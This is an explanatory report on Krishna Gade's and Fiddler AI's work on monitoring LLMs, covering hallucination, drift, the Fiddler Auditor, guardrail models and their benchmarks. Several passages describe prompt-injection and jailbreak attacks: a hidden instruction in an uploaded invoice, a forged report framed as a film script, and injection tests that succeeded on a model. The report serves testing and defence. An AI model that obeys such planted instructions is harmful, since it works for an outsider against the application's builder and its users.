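# Krishna Gade on trust in large language models: hallucination, safety and observability

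## What does Krishna Gade say can go wrong when companies deploy language models?

Krishna Gade is a software engineer and the co-founder and chief executive of Fiddler AI, a California company that sells software for monitoring AI systems. He worked as an engineer at Microsoft and Twitter, headed data engineering at Pinterest, and then managed engineers on Facebook's News Feed. His team there built a tool named "Why am I seeing this?", which explained to Facebook's staff why a model had picked a given story or advertisement. He founded Fiddler in October 2018 because Facebook and Google could build such tools themselves and he thought other companies would want them too, as he explained in Cerebral Valley's *Fiddler is enriching AI observability for the enterprise*. Fiddler's first product explained single decisions of predictive models, which turn a set of inputs into a score. If a bank's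 model scored a card payment 0.8 for fraud, the software varied the amount, the location and the other inputs, recorded how the score changed, and calculated how much each input had contributed. In November 2026 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike agreed to buy Fiddler for a reported $400 million (Otto, 2026, *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*).

Since early 2023 Gade has written and spoken mostly about large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. He argues that companies have less room for error than the makers of consumer products. It was "okay for a consumer chatbot like ChatGPT to hallucinate", he said in SuperDataScience's *How to Catch and Fix Harmful Generative A.I. Outputs* (2023), because users forgive it. The banks and insurers among his customers wanted assistants that answer questions from their policy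 documents. For them, an answer that is wrong, unsafe or biased, or that reveals private data, is a business problem.

### The terms

Eight terms recur in this discussion. An insurer's chatbot can illustrate all of them.

- Hallucination is output stated as fact that is false or has no support in the material the model received. The chatbot quotes a 60-day cancellation period that appears in no policy.
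- Toxicity is abusive, hateful or inflammatory language. The chatbot insults a customer who complains.
- Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an outsider's instructions in place of those of the application's builder. A claimant hides "recommend full payment" in an uploaded repair invoice, and the model obeys.
- A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model produce what its safety rules forbid. A user asks for a forged damage report and presents it as a scene in a film script.
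- Data leakage is the exposure of personal or confidential information through a model's inputs, outputs or outside services. One customer's question brings up another customer's medical history.
- Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching relevant documents and giving them to the model so that it answers from them. The chatbot looks up the customer's policy before it answers a question about flood cover.
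- Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives or in how well it performs. After a storm, questions about roofs crowd out questions about premiums.
- Observability means recording and measuring a system's inputs, steps and outputs, so that people can judge its behaviour and trace faults. An engineer can pull up a wrong answer together with the documents the chatbot had fetched for it.

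Gade uses "hallucination" more loosely. In *On Generative AI. Q&A with Krishna Gade* (2023), he applied it to replies unrelated to the prompt as well as false ones. He attributed hallucinations to errors in training data and to models generating text from statistical patterns without a deep understanding of what it means. The second cause matters more for a company, since it would remain even if every training document were accurate. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) helps by giving the model the right document, but it isn't a general safety measure. Sebastian Gehrmann, head of responsible AI at Bloomberg, argued in TWIML AI's *RAG Risks* (2025) that it can make a model's output less safe.

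### The 2023 argument for monitoring

Gade's fullest early statement of these risks is *The Missing Link in Generative AI*, a Fiddler blog post from April 2023 that he wrote with his colleagues Amit Paka and Krishnaram Kenthapadi. They list inaccuracy, cost, lack of interpretability, bias and discrimination, loss of privacy, lack of robustness, fake and misleading content, and copyright. They argue that most of these problems can appear after release, so companies have to keep evaluating a model for as long as they use it.

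They recommend that a company monitor whether answers are correct, mainly by collecting user feedback, and whether performance declines over time. It should also track what it pays the model's supplier, how long users wait, and which prompts leave them frustrated after several attempts. Safety monitoring covers both objectionable requests and objectionable replies. The company should also compare versions of a model before switching to a new one.

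The "missing link" of the title refers to a diagram. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had described the technology behind generative AI as a stack, with applications at the top, then the models, and hubs where developers share models. Gade and his co-authors add a monitoring layer that connects to all of these and reads their inputs and outputs. Fiddler sold that layer, so their case needs more support than a diagram. They cite well-known failures, such as the factual error in Google's advertisement for its Bard chatbot, but don't compare companies that monitored their models with companies that did not.

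Gade and Paka had published the better argument for monitoring three weeks earlier, in Fiddler's *LLMOps*. They call incorrect output the most common problem with these models and warn of models "failing silently". Ordinary monitoring can often detect a failure in ordinary software because a page does not load or a server returns an error code. But when a language model invents a refund rule, it returns a fluent sentence at normal speed. The usual logs don't distinguish that sentence from a good answer, so somebody has to examine the content.

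Fiddler's original speciality, explaining models, was harder to apply to large language models, so the company had to rely mainly on monitoring. In the April post, the three authors say that how to explain such complex models is still being actively researched. One option is to have the model write out its reasoning, though they warn that the reasons it gives can be convincing but faulty. Another is to train a simple model to imitate the large one and explain the simple one instead, though they concede that such an explanation "might not be of the highest fidelity".

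### Drift as a stand-in for quality

The argument for monitoring has a weak step, because a language model's performance can be hard to measure. A bank eventually learns which payments were fraudulent and can count the ones its model missed. Gade, Paka and Kenthapadi write that for generated text the notion of a correct response is "often ill-defined", and that even where a company can measure performance, it may not be able to do so in real time. They propose monitoring the inputs as well. A change in users' questions can serve as a warning, because the model may do worse on questions that differ from earlier ones.

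To compare questions, the software converts each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. It then compares recent embeddings with a baseline. The Fiddler post shows how such a measure changes with the mix of topics in a set of news articles.

One common way to compute drift begins by sorting the baseline embeddings into clusters, which correspond roughly to topics. Let p_i be the share of baseline prompts in cluster i, q_i the share this week, and m_i the average of the two. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is then

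D = ½ Σ p_i log₂(p_i / m_i) + ½ Σ q_i log₂(q_i / m_i)

D is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sets have no cluster in common. Suppose the insurer's chatbot handles three topics, and a storm changes what people ask about. The figures are invented.

| Topic | Share of questions at launch | Share after the storm | Answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 50% | 80% | 1% |
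| Premiums | 30% | 10% | 4% |
| Changes of address | 20% | 10% | 2% |

D rises from 0 to about 0.075, while the overall error rate falls from 2.1% to 1.4% because customers now ask mostly about the topic the chatbot handles best. An alarm set to go off when D reached 0.05 would have sounded even though the error rate had fallen.

Now suppose the questions stay exactly as they were at launch, but the model's supplier releases a new version that makes up figures more readily. The share of wrong answers about claims rises from 1% to 10%, and the overall error rate roughly triples, to 6.6%. The overall error rate is the sum of q_i × e_i, where e_i is the error rate within topic i. D measures drift in the prompts, which depends only on the q_i, so it stays at 0.

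Drift is still useful because when it rises, customers may be asking about things nobody tested, which is a good reason to read a sample of the new conversations. Gade and his co-authors have good support for their claim that a model "may not perform as expected" after such a shift, but less for their proposal to treat the shift as an indicator of worse performance. Their other suggestion, user feedback, provides direct evidence of errors, but it misses the errors that users believe, since a customer who trusts an invented refund rule has no reason to press the thumbs-down button.

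### The Machinecon talk and the MOOD stack

By 2024 Gade was placing more emphasis on measuring the models' answers. AIM Research's *AI Observability* reports a talk he gave that year at the Machinecon conference, in which he divided the work into three tasks. Evaluation tests an application before release, monitoring tracks it in use and alerts people when a measure changes, and protection adds guardrails that can block or change a prompt or a response. For hallucination, he proposed measuring whether an answer is relevant, coherent and faithful to its source material. He listed personal information, jailbreaks and harm to the brand as safety concerns, and cost and delay as operational ones. Small language models that Fiddler called trust models would do much of the scoring.

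He placed these tasks within what he called the MOOD stack, which stands for modeling, orchestration, observability and data. He and Paka had introduced it that March in Fiddler's *The New Stack for LLMOps*. The data layer holds prompts, responses, test sets and embeddings, often in a database built to search embeddings. In the modeling layer, a company chooses one or more language models and adapts them. Orchestration software connects models, data and business systems in one workflow, and LangChain and LlamaIndex are the popular choices. Observability is the top layer, for which the post names Fiddler.

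Gade and Paka compare MOOD with LAMP, the set of programs (Linux, Apache, MySQL and PHP) that developers used to build much of the early web. The comparison is somewhat generous, because LAMP names four particular programs that a developer could install together, whereas MOOD names four kinds of product, each with competing suppliers. Gade and Paka write that the industry had converged on the four layers, but they give no figures for how many companies used an observability product. Gade told Cerebral Valley that observability was "the most critical layer". An application needs a model to run but doesn't need observability, which is presumably why so many companies had left observability out. His claim makes sense if he meant that observability is the most critical layer for deciding whether to trust an application, and that depends on how well the measurements work.

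### The Air Canada case

Gade's standard example of a failure is Air Canada. He told Cerebral Valley that the airline's "hallucinating chatbot" gave a customer a "made-up response" about a refund. AIM Research's account of his Machinecon talk also mentions litigation and, in the reporter's words, "severe reputational damage". In the talk, Gade said more generally that AI failures had "hurt the brand reputation" of companies and cost some of them money.

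*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, records the case. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. According to the reply, customers who needed to travel immediately or "have already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply also linked to a page on which the airline ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction within a week, but Air Canada refused. An airline representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

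Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He wrote that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02: C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees.

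The decision supports Gade's point about responsibility. A company that gives customers a chatbot has to take care that its answers are right, and it cannot blame the software. The case is weaker evidence for the other two points. Rivers made no finding about reputation. CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information* shows that the ruling drew press coverage, but coverage does not measure a loss of bookings or goodwill.

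It is also unclear whether a language model was involved. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the exchange took place weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An older chatbot with one badly written scripted reply could have given the same answer. Either way, checking the answer against the airline's web page would have exposed the contradiction. Monitoring for input drift would probably not have caught the error, since questions about bereavement fares are routine for an airline.

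In *Building Trust in AI*, an article based on a podcast interview, Gade recalls prospective customers who did not want to become the next company with a public AI failure. He says this fear created the market for his product.

### How far hallucination persists

Gade made his first arguments when GPT-4 was new. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable but still state falsehoods, at very different rates. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, published in October, reported 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model.

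The firm calls this figure the hallucination rate. Among the questions the model did not get right, it is the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know. A rate of 59% therefore does not mean that 59% of all answers are false. GPT-6.2 Astra in fact had the second-highest accuracy on the test, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

Two hypothetical models are each asked 1,000 questions. Model A answers 900 correctly and guesses on 59% of the other 100, giving 59 false answers. Model B answers 400 correctly and guesses on 4% of the other 600, giving 24 false answers and 576 refusals. If model A instead answered 970 correctly and still guessed on 59% of the rest, it would give about 18 false answers, fewer than model B.

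A company's error rate also depends on things the test does not measure. Its customers ask different questions, many of them easier. If its application fetches documents, the likely errors are misreading a document or fetching the wrong one. The company may also instruct the model to pass doubtful cases to a person. The 59% is still good reason to worry that a model with broad knowledge may answer confidently when it lacks the information. To learn how often its chatbot is wrong, the insurer would have to grade a sample of the chatbot's conversations.

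It would also have to repeat the exercise when the model changes. In September 2026 LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported significantly fewer hallucinations with that model. About ten weeks later OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and developers who tried it reported more hallucination, according to *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园). In 2023 Gade, Paka and Kenthapadi advised companies changing models to send copies of real requests to the new version, keep its replies from customers, and compare them with the old version's before switching.

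## How does Fiddler Auditor test a model before release?

Comparing two models on real requests works only for a chatbot that already has customers. To test models before release, Fiddler built the Auditor, a free Python package that asks a language model the same question in different words and checks the answers. Fiddler released it on 23 May 2023. Amal Iyer, the data scientist who created it, and Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Fiddler's chief scientist, wrote the announcement. They cite the April post by Kenthapadi, Gade and Paka for the risks of releasing an untested model.

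On the SuperDataScience podcast in June 2023, Gade compared the Auditor to an investigator who asks a suspect the same question in different ways to find out whether the suspect is lying. He also described it as an extension of Fiddler's older software for explaining fraud scores and other predictions. A fraud score should change when the payment amount changes, but a paraphrase keeps the meaning of the question, so a different answer is a fault.

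### The procedure

A test has five steps.

1. The developer supplies a prompt, along with any instructions or documents that the application would send with it. A developer who knows the right answer can add it as a reference answer.
2. A second language model paraphrases the prompt. Fiddler's examples use five paraphrases.
3. The model under test answers the original prompt and every paraphrase.
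4. The Auditor compares the answers. If there is a reference answer, it compares each answer with that, which tests correctness. Otherwise it compares the answers to the paraphrases with the answer to the original prompt, which tests robustness.
5. A report lists each version of the question beside its answer and highlights the failures.

The comparison can't require identical wording, because two good answers rarely match word for word. The Auditor therefore converts each answer into an embedding, as drift monitoring does with users' questions, and calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists of numbers. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* includes this among the most common measures of whether two sentences mean the same. For embeddings a and b,

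similarity(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, about 0 when they have nothing in common, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. An answer passes if its similarity reaches a threshold, which Fiddler set at 0.7 in its demonstration of the tool.

Gade wanted companies to repeat this for many prompts. He described a report for a bank's risk managers that would cover a thousand prompts and give an overall robustness score, the percentage of prompts with inconsistent answers, and examples of the failures. It would also count unsafe or toxic responses and leaks of private data.

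### The launch example

Fiddler AI's demonstration video, *Fiddler Auditor*, shows the example from the launch. The developers told OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to answer concisely and asked it to name the popular drink that was "scientifically proven to extend your life expectancy by many decades". No such drink exists, and the reference answer said so in the question's own wording, beginning "No popular drink".

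The model's answer, "red wine", failed, and only one of the five paraphrases produced the desired answer. The developers had set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero, so the changes in wording probably caused most of the variation. Gade said on the podcast that versions of this question had also produced "water" and "orange juice".

The example illustrates the method well, but it is one prompt, which Fiddler chose, on a model that OpenAI retired in January 2024. It doesn't measure how often that model made things up, or how often later models do. The question also assumes something false, so it tests whether a model will reject a false premise, while most of an insurer's customers ask about things that exist.

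### Testing a bank's chatbot

Iyer gave a more realistic demonstration in Fiddler AI's recorded workshop *Evaluating LLMs with Fiddler Auditor* in November 2023. He wrote instructions for the chatbot of an invented bank, NewAge, and ran it on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The instructions said that the bank offered accounts and mortgages but didn't mention student loans. Iyer then asked the chatbot how to apply for a student loan. His reference answer was an apology and an admission that the chatbot lacked the information.

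Two of the six answers passed. When a paraphrase asked for "the steps involved" in applying, the model gave steps for a loan the bank did not offer. Iyer then changed "also" to "only" in the sentence about mortgages, and all six answers passed. He concluded that developers should test the whole application, including the documents it gives the model, because changing one word in those documents had changed the result.

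That is useful for a developer, and it is probably the best argument for using the Auditor. But Iyer changed the instructions after seeing the failures and then reran the same test. To learn whether the change also improved answers to other questions, he would have needed to test new ones, such as questions about car loans or credit cards.

### Two answers that differ by a "not"

Embeddings are good at recognising a shared topic. The Auditor uses the Sentence Transformers embedding package. *Semantic Textual Similarity*, part of the package's documentation, gives "The new movie is awesome" a similarity score of 0.89 with "The new movie is so great" and 0.05 with a sentence about a dog in a garden. Contradictions are harder to recognise with embeddings, because a sentence and its denial have the same topic and almost the same words.

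Suppose an embedding had only three numbers. The first two represent the topic (insurance cover and floods), and the third is positive for a denial and negative for an assertion. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers without such tidy meanings, and the figures in this table are invented.

| Answer | Embedding | Similarity to the reference | Result at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your policy does not cover flood damage" (reference) | (3, 3, 1) | 1.00 | Pass |
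| "Your policy does cover flood damage" | (3, 3, −1) | 17/19 = 0.89 | Pass |
| "No" | (0, 0, 1) | 1/√19 = 0.23 | Fail |

The false answer passes because it agrees with the reference on the two large numbers and differs only on the small one, while the correct answer fails because it is short. The launch example avoided this problem because "red wine" looks nothing like the reference sentence. A full sentence claiming that a popular drink had been proven to extend life might well have scored high.

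Raising the threshold would catch some false answers, but it would also reject more correct ones that use different words. The right threshold also depends on the embedding model. LlamaIndex offers a similar test with a default threshold of 0.8. In an example from its documentation, an apology for not having enough context to answer scores 0.72 when compared with a long explanation of the colour of the sky. It fails at 0.8 but would have passed at the 0.7 used in Fiddler's demonstration. A developer therefore has to grade some answers by hand before choosing a threshold that separates the good ones from the bad.

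### Using a language model as the judge

Iyer acknowledged in the workshop that embeddings may not be enough for questions that need specific facts, such as a request for three features of a product. His alternative was an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's output. The Auditor gives the judge the answers to the original question and to a paraphrase, and the judge returns a verdict on whether the answers are consistent, along with its reasons. Iyer asked for reasons because he thought writing them helped the judge work through the answers.

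This kind of judge reads both sentences together, so it is much more likely to detect a "not". Iyer used GPT-4 to grade GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fiddler had also tried having GPT-3.5 grade itself, which was cheaper, but he warned that errors could compound and that reviewers might still have to read every answer. With GPT-4, reviewers could concentrate on the answers it flagged. He did not say how often GPT-4 was right.

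### Consistency as a sign of truth

Iyer's test of the judge also shows that robustness testing can pass an unsupported answer if the model repeats it. He asked the bank's chatbot about the penalty for falling below the minimum balance in a savings account. The instructions gave no figure, but the model answered $10 a month. It repeated the $10 for two of the five paraphrases, and GPT-4 graded those two answers as consistent and flagged the other three.

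The two answers that passed were false. The judge had correctly passed them, because Iyer had asked it whether the answers agreed, and they did. Since the test compared each reply with the original answer, which was also invented, a reply admitting that the chatbot did not know the penalty would have failed. Iyer could still see from the report that something was wrong with this question, which is what he needed. He added the bank's actual charges to the instructions, and all the answers then agreed.

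If the model had said $10 all six times, the report would have shown no fault. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, each worded several ways. It gets 80 right every time, makes up a different answer for each wording of another 12, and gives the same wrong answer to every wording of each of the last 8. A perfect consistency test flags the 12 and passes the other 88, of which 8, or about 9%, are wrong. Gade's comparison with an investigator has the same limit. Repeated questioning can expose a suspect who is making up a story, but a sincerely mistaken witness will give the same wrong answer each time.

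Researchers have studied disagreement between answers as a sign of hallucination more rigorously. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published the best-known method in *Nature* in 2024, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They put the same question to a model several times, with some randomness, and sort the answers into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together only if each implies the other, so "covered" and "not covered" go into separate groups. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

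H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

If six answers all give a penalty of $10, H is 0. If three say $10 and the others say $5, $15 and $25, H is about 1.8 bits, and the model is probably guessing. Farquhar and colleagues found that H predicted wrong answers better than earlier measures of uncertainty. They limited the claim to confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily between attempts, and excluded errors a model makes consistently because it learned something false.

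Those consistent errors matter more as models improve. Hexiang Tan and colleagues reported in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) that larger models made far fewer errors that varied across repeated answers, but at least as many that stayed the same. The detection methods they tested performed poorly on the consistent errors. This supports Iyer's use of the test, since he took varying answers as evidence that the model was uncertain or lacked a source, but it gives little support for treating agreement as evidence of truth. A company that wants to know whether answers are correct needs someone to write reference answers.

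### Testing for prompt injection

In July 2023 Iyer and his colleague Karen He extended the Auditor to test for prompt injection. They explain on Fiddler AI's blog that a developer can define a custom transformation, a short piece of code that changes the prompt however the developer likes. Theirs paraphrased a harmless request and added an instruction to do something else. The Auditor's report then shows whether the model kept to its original task. When they tested text-davinci-003, which they had told to translate sentences into French, three of five injection attempts succeeded.

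The five attempts repeated the same attack and varied only the harmless part of the prompt, so a model that resisted all of them might still fail against a differently worded attack. Real attackers also adapt when an attempt fails, which a fixed list of tests does not reproduce.

The test is more informative for comparing defences. In the November workshop, Iyer added a warning to the bank's instructions that users might try to trick the chatbot, but GPT-3.5 Turbo still carried out the added task. He ran the same test on a version of the model that OpenAI had released that week, and it ignored the added task. He advised developers who switched to the new version to rerun their other tests, because they had run them on the old one.

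### What the test leaves out, and the Auditor today

Six passes are weak evidence even about a single question. If the six wordings were a random sample of the ways customers ask it, a model that failed on 39% of wordings would pass all six about one time in twenty (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). They are not a random sample, because a language model wrote the paraphrases. Customers misspell words, leave out details, ask two things at once and refer to something they said earlier. Version 0.0.2 of the Auditor added typing errors, which covers a little of this.

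Other failures arise only after release, for example when the insurer changes a policy document, a storm brings questions that nobody tested, or the supplier updates the model. In the conference slides *Deploying Trustworthy Generative AI*, Kenthapadi (2023) separates validation before release from monitoring afterwards, and cites research on how ChatGPT's behaviour had changed over time. On the day the Auditor launched, Fiddler AI told companies in *Fiddler Introduces End-to-End Workflow for Robust Generative AI* that they would also need continuous monitoring.

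The Auditor appears to be dormant. Fiddler published the latest version, 0.0.5, on 8 November 2023. About eleven months later, the security company Snyk rated the project's maintenance "Inactive" in *fiddler-auditor*. The release notes in Safety's *Fiddler-auditor* show that version 0.0.5 only updated the example notebooks and the packages the Auditor depends on. The previous version had added LLM judging.

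Fiddler AI's current documentation describes a different toolkit, Fiddler Evals. The developer supplies questions with expected answers, and separate evaluators score the application's replies for relevance, conciseness, toxicity, personal information and faithfulness to a supplied document. The introductory examples include no paraphrasing step, so a developer who followed them would test only one wording of each question.

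## How do Fiddler's trust models and guardrails work, and how accurate are they?

In his 2024 Machinecon talk, Gade proposed using trust models to judge an LLM's answers to live customer questions, for which developers can't write reference answers in advance as they can for test questions. AIM Research quotes him describing trust models as "small language models that are essentially evaluating your LLMs". He told Cerebral Valley that he had met the same problem in web search. Microsoft's Bing relied on people to rate results as excellent or poor, but they could not rate every search. A small model trained for the task could score every answer, and people could then concentrate on the problem areas.

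Fiddler first used its trust models for monitoring. According to Fiddler's announcement, its 2024 "enrichments" attach scores to stored prompts and responses, for example for faithfulness, toxicity and jailbreak attempts. In January 2025 Fiddler launched Fiddler Guardrails, which scores a prompt or response while the user waits, so the application can reject it. The company renamed the trust models Centor Models in May 2026, according to Fiddler's *Product Releases* (2026).

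### Following one answer

Josh Rubin, Fiddler's principal AI scientist, gives an example of an unfaithful answer in his September 2024 conference slides, *AI All the Way Down*. A user asks what inspired *Macbeth*, and the application fetches a passage about how the Gunpowder Plot partly inspired the play. The language model replies that the inspiration was a local legend about a brave Scottish king. The reply sounds plausible, but nothing in the passage supports it.

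With Fiddler's current guardrail, such an answer goes through four steps.

1. The application sends the faithfulness model the answer and the passage.
2. The model returns a score from 0 (unsupported) to 1 (well supported). Fiddler gives an example in its documentation that scores 0.194.
3. The application compares the score with a threshold. Fiddler recommends 0.5 and treats anything lower as a likely hallucination.
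4. The application shows the answer, replaces it with a prepared reply, or asks the language model to try again.

Rubin explains that developers can build such a model by training a small language model on examples of faithful and unfaithful answers. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a claim as faithful if an ordinary reader would agree that it is true according to the document.

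The faithfulness model does not receive the user's question, so a chatbot answer that correctly quotes the policy on fire should pass even if the customer asked about flood cover. Fiddler measures relevance separately.

### Scoring afterwards and blocking in real time

Rubin distinguishes two uses for the scores. A company can calculate them after the conversation and look for patterns, such as a topic on which the chatbot often makes things up. A delay of several seconds does no harm in this case, but the customer has already read the answer. A company can also use the scores as what Rubin calls a circuit breaker, which checks each answer before the customer sees it. Every customer then waits for the check, including the great majority whose answers are fine.

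Until recently, if a guardrail check timed out, Fiddler's integrations with several other companies' AI gateways let the message through by default. According to Fiddler's *Product Releases*, from release 26.30 the integrations block any content they could not scan, including text that is too long, unless the customer chooses otherwise. This closes a gap in protection, but a fault in the guardrail can now stop a working chatbot from answering.

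### Unsafe content, personal information and credentials

The safety model takes one piece of text and returns 11 scores. Nine are for illegal, hateful, harassing, racist, sexist, violent, sexual, harmful and unethical content, and the other two are for jailbreaking and roleplaying. Fiddler now recommends a threshold of 0.5 for all 11. Earlier versions used 0.1, and Fiddler warns that customers who keep the old setting will block harmless messages. A company therefore has to check its thresholds again after a model update.

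Determined attackers can defeat injection and jailbreak detectors, as Fiddler's *Hidden Costs of Calling External LLMs* acknowledges.

General safety categories may also fail to cover a company's own rules. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested several widely used safety models on requests that broke financial industry rules. It reports that one version of Meta's LlamaGuard caught 81% of the forbidden requests but also flagged 79% of the permitted ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Both versions of Google's ShieldGemma caught none. The published comparison did not include Fiddler's model, but a bank would have good reason to test it on the bank's own rules.

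The personal-information model checks for 12 kinds of data by default, including names, addresses and card numbers, and for 27 in its widest setting. A separate setting covers health data such as medications. The model returns the position of each item, so the application can remove a card number and keep the rest of the message. Because the model receives only the text, it can identify an address but not whether the address belongs to the customer who is asking. It therefore can't establish whether an insurer's chatbot has leaked personal information.

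Fiddler uses conventional software to look for passwords, access keys and other credentials. The software recognises about 42 known formats and labels other suspicious strings "Possible Secret". The check takes less than a millisecond.

### The case for small models

Fiddler's main argument for small models is that they are fast enough to use as a circuit breaker. Rubin says an LLM judge takes hundreds of milliseconds and a small specialist model takes tens. At the 2025 launch, Fiddler claimed a delay under 100 milliseconds and a capacity of over 5 million requests a day, an average of 58 a second. It now claims results in under 80 milliseconds. These are the company's own figures. In its cost calculator, Fiddler allows 100 milliseconds for each 1,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), so a long document would take more computing time.

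A second advantage is privacy. A customer can run the trust models in a private cloud, or on a network with no outside connection, so it does not have to send its data to another company. This applies to the Centor Models but not to every score Fiddler offers, since Fiddler's documentation lists OpenAI as the provider for the enrichments that measure relevance, conciseness and coherence. Customers who want a general-purpose judge without an outside provider can use Ministral 3 8B, which Fiddler hosts.

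The third argument is cost. Fiddler uses the name "Evaluation Trust Tax" for what a company pays an outside provider when it sends each interaction to that provider's model for grading. The bill grows with the number of interactions, their length and the number of checks. Fiddler's *TCO Calculator for Evaluations* estimates it as

annual cost = interactions per day × 365 × checks × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

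A Centor Model instead runs on a rented graphics processor (GPU), which costs the same whether it is busy or idle. At Fiddler's assumed price of about $0.80 an hour, one processor costs $7,050 a year.

Suppose each interaction has 2,000 tokens and needs three checks, and the outside judge is GPT-5.4 nano. It is the cheapest model on Fiddler's list, at $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.25 per million output tokens. Fiddler's formula counts 30% of the interaction as output, which is questionable because a judge reads the chatbot's answer and doesn't have to repeat it. The third column below shows the cost when the whole interaction counts as input and the output is a 100-token verdict.

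| Interactions per day | Outside judge, Fiddler's formula | Outside judge, short verdict | Centor Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $5,600 | $2,900 | $7,050 |
| 100,000 | $112,800 | $57,500 | $7,050 |

The outside judge is cheaper for the small company under either method, and Fiddler says on the calculator page that this can happen. At 100,000 interactions a day, the Centor Models cost about 90% less. The correction halves the "tax", but the Centor Models are still cheaper for large companies. The figures leave out the fee for Fiddler's platform.

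Companies can also save money by grading only some interactions. *LLM evaluation costs*, by Fiddler's competitor Arize, recommends sampling and filtering, with expensive judges reserved for uncertain or consequential cases. Fiddler objects that a sample will miss rare and serious events. Sampling is enough to follow a trend. If 2% of answers are unfaithful, a random sample of 1,000 will usually give an estimate between about 1% and 3%, but it can't block a bad answer outside the sample.

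Fiddler overstates what this difference costs. The calculator assumes by default that one in 10,000 interactions causes an incident and that each incident costs $25,000. On those assumptions, a company that had 100,000 interactions a day and graded only 10% of them would miss nine incidents a day, at a cost of $82 million a year. Fiddler puts this cost at zero for Centor Models because they score every interaction, but a model can score an interaction without detecting that something is wrong with it. If the models caught 90% of incidents, the company would still miss one a day, at a cost of about $9 million a year.

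### Fiddler's April 2025 benchmark

How many incidents the models do catch is the harder question. The most detailed evidence on Fiddler's own models is Fiddler's *Enterprise Guardrails Benchmarks Analysis* (2025). The company ran its models and several competitors on public datasets of jailbreaks, toxic text, and questions with answers. It reports two measures of accuracy. F1 combines the share of bad items that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct:

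F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false flags + missed items)

AUC is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen bad item as worse than a randomly chosen good one. A perfect detector scores 1 on both measures, and random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| System | Jailbreak F1 | Toxicity F1 | Faithfulness F1 | Time for a faithfulness check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiddler | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 120 ms |
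| Amazon Bedrock | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 260 ms |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 165 ms |
| OpenAI Moderation | not tested | 0.88 | not tested | not tested |
| Ragas with GPT-4o | not tested | not tested | 0.74 | 8,200 ms |

Fiddler's AUC was 0.98 for jailbreaks, 0.96 for toxicity and 0.89 for faithfulness. Its models led every comparison, though only slightly ahead of Amazon, and did worst on hallucination. The same page advertises response times under 100 milliseconds, but the measured times were 105 to 120.

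Fiddler says that none of the test examples were in its training data, but it doesn't name the datasets or give the number of examples or any margin of error. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the test or judge whether a lead of 0.02 is meaningful. Fiddler also reports the "best F1". If that is the highest F1 across all possible thresholds, the comparison favours Fiddler, because its continuous scores allow many more thresholds than the low, medium and high levels that Amazon's and Azure's products offered.

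The comparison with an LLM judge is also narrow, because it tested only Ragas with GPT-4o. Ragas is a package that breaks an answer into separate claims and has a language model check them, which may explain much of the eight-second delay. A different prompt might have done better with the same model, and much newer judges than GPT-4o are now available. Fiddler has also updated its own models since the benchmark, including those for faithfulness and safety, so the results no longer describe either side very well.

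### What independent researchers have found

No independent test of Fiddler's models appears to have been published, but research on similar detectors can show what accuracy is plausible and whether small models can match large ones.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on four sets of summaries that people had checked for hallucinations. Several of the researchers work for Vectara, which makes its own detector. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful summaries a detector passes and the share of unfaithful ones it flags. Guessing scores 50% on this measure.

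GPT-4o did best, with an average of 77.4%. Bespoke-MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for the task, reached 73.5%, compared with 67.8% for the best general-purpose model of about that size. This supports Fiddler's view that special training makes a small model a much better judge, though GPT-4o still scored higher. The prompt also mattered, as GPT-4o averaged 73.0% with the Ragas prompt, the one used in Fiddler's benchmark.

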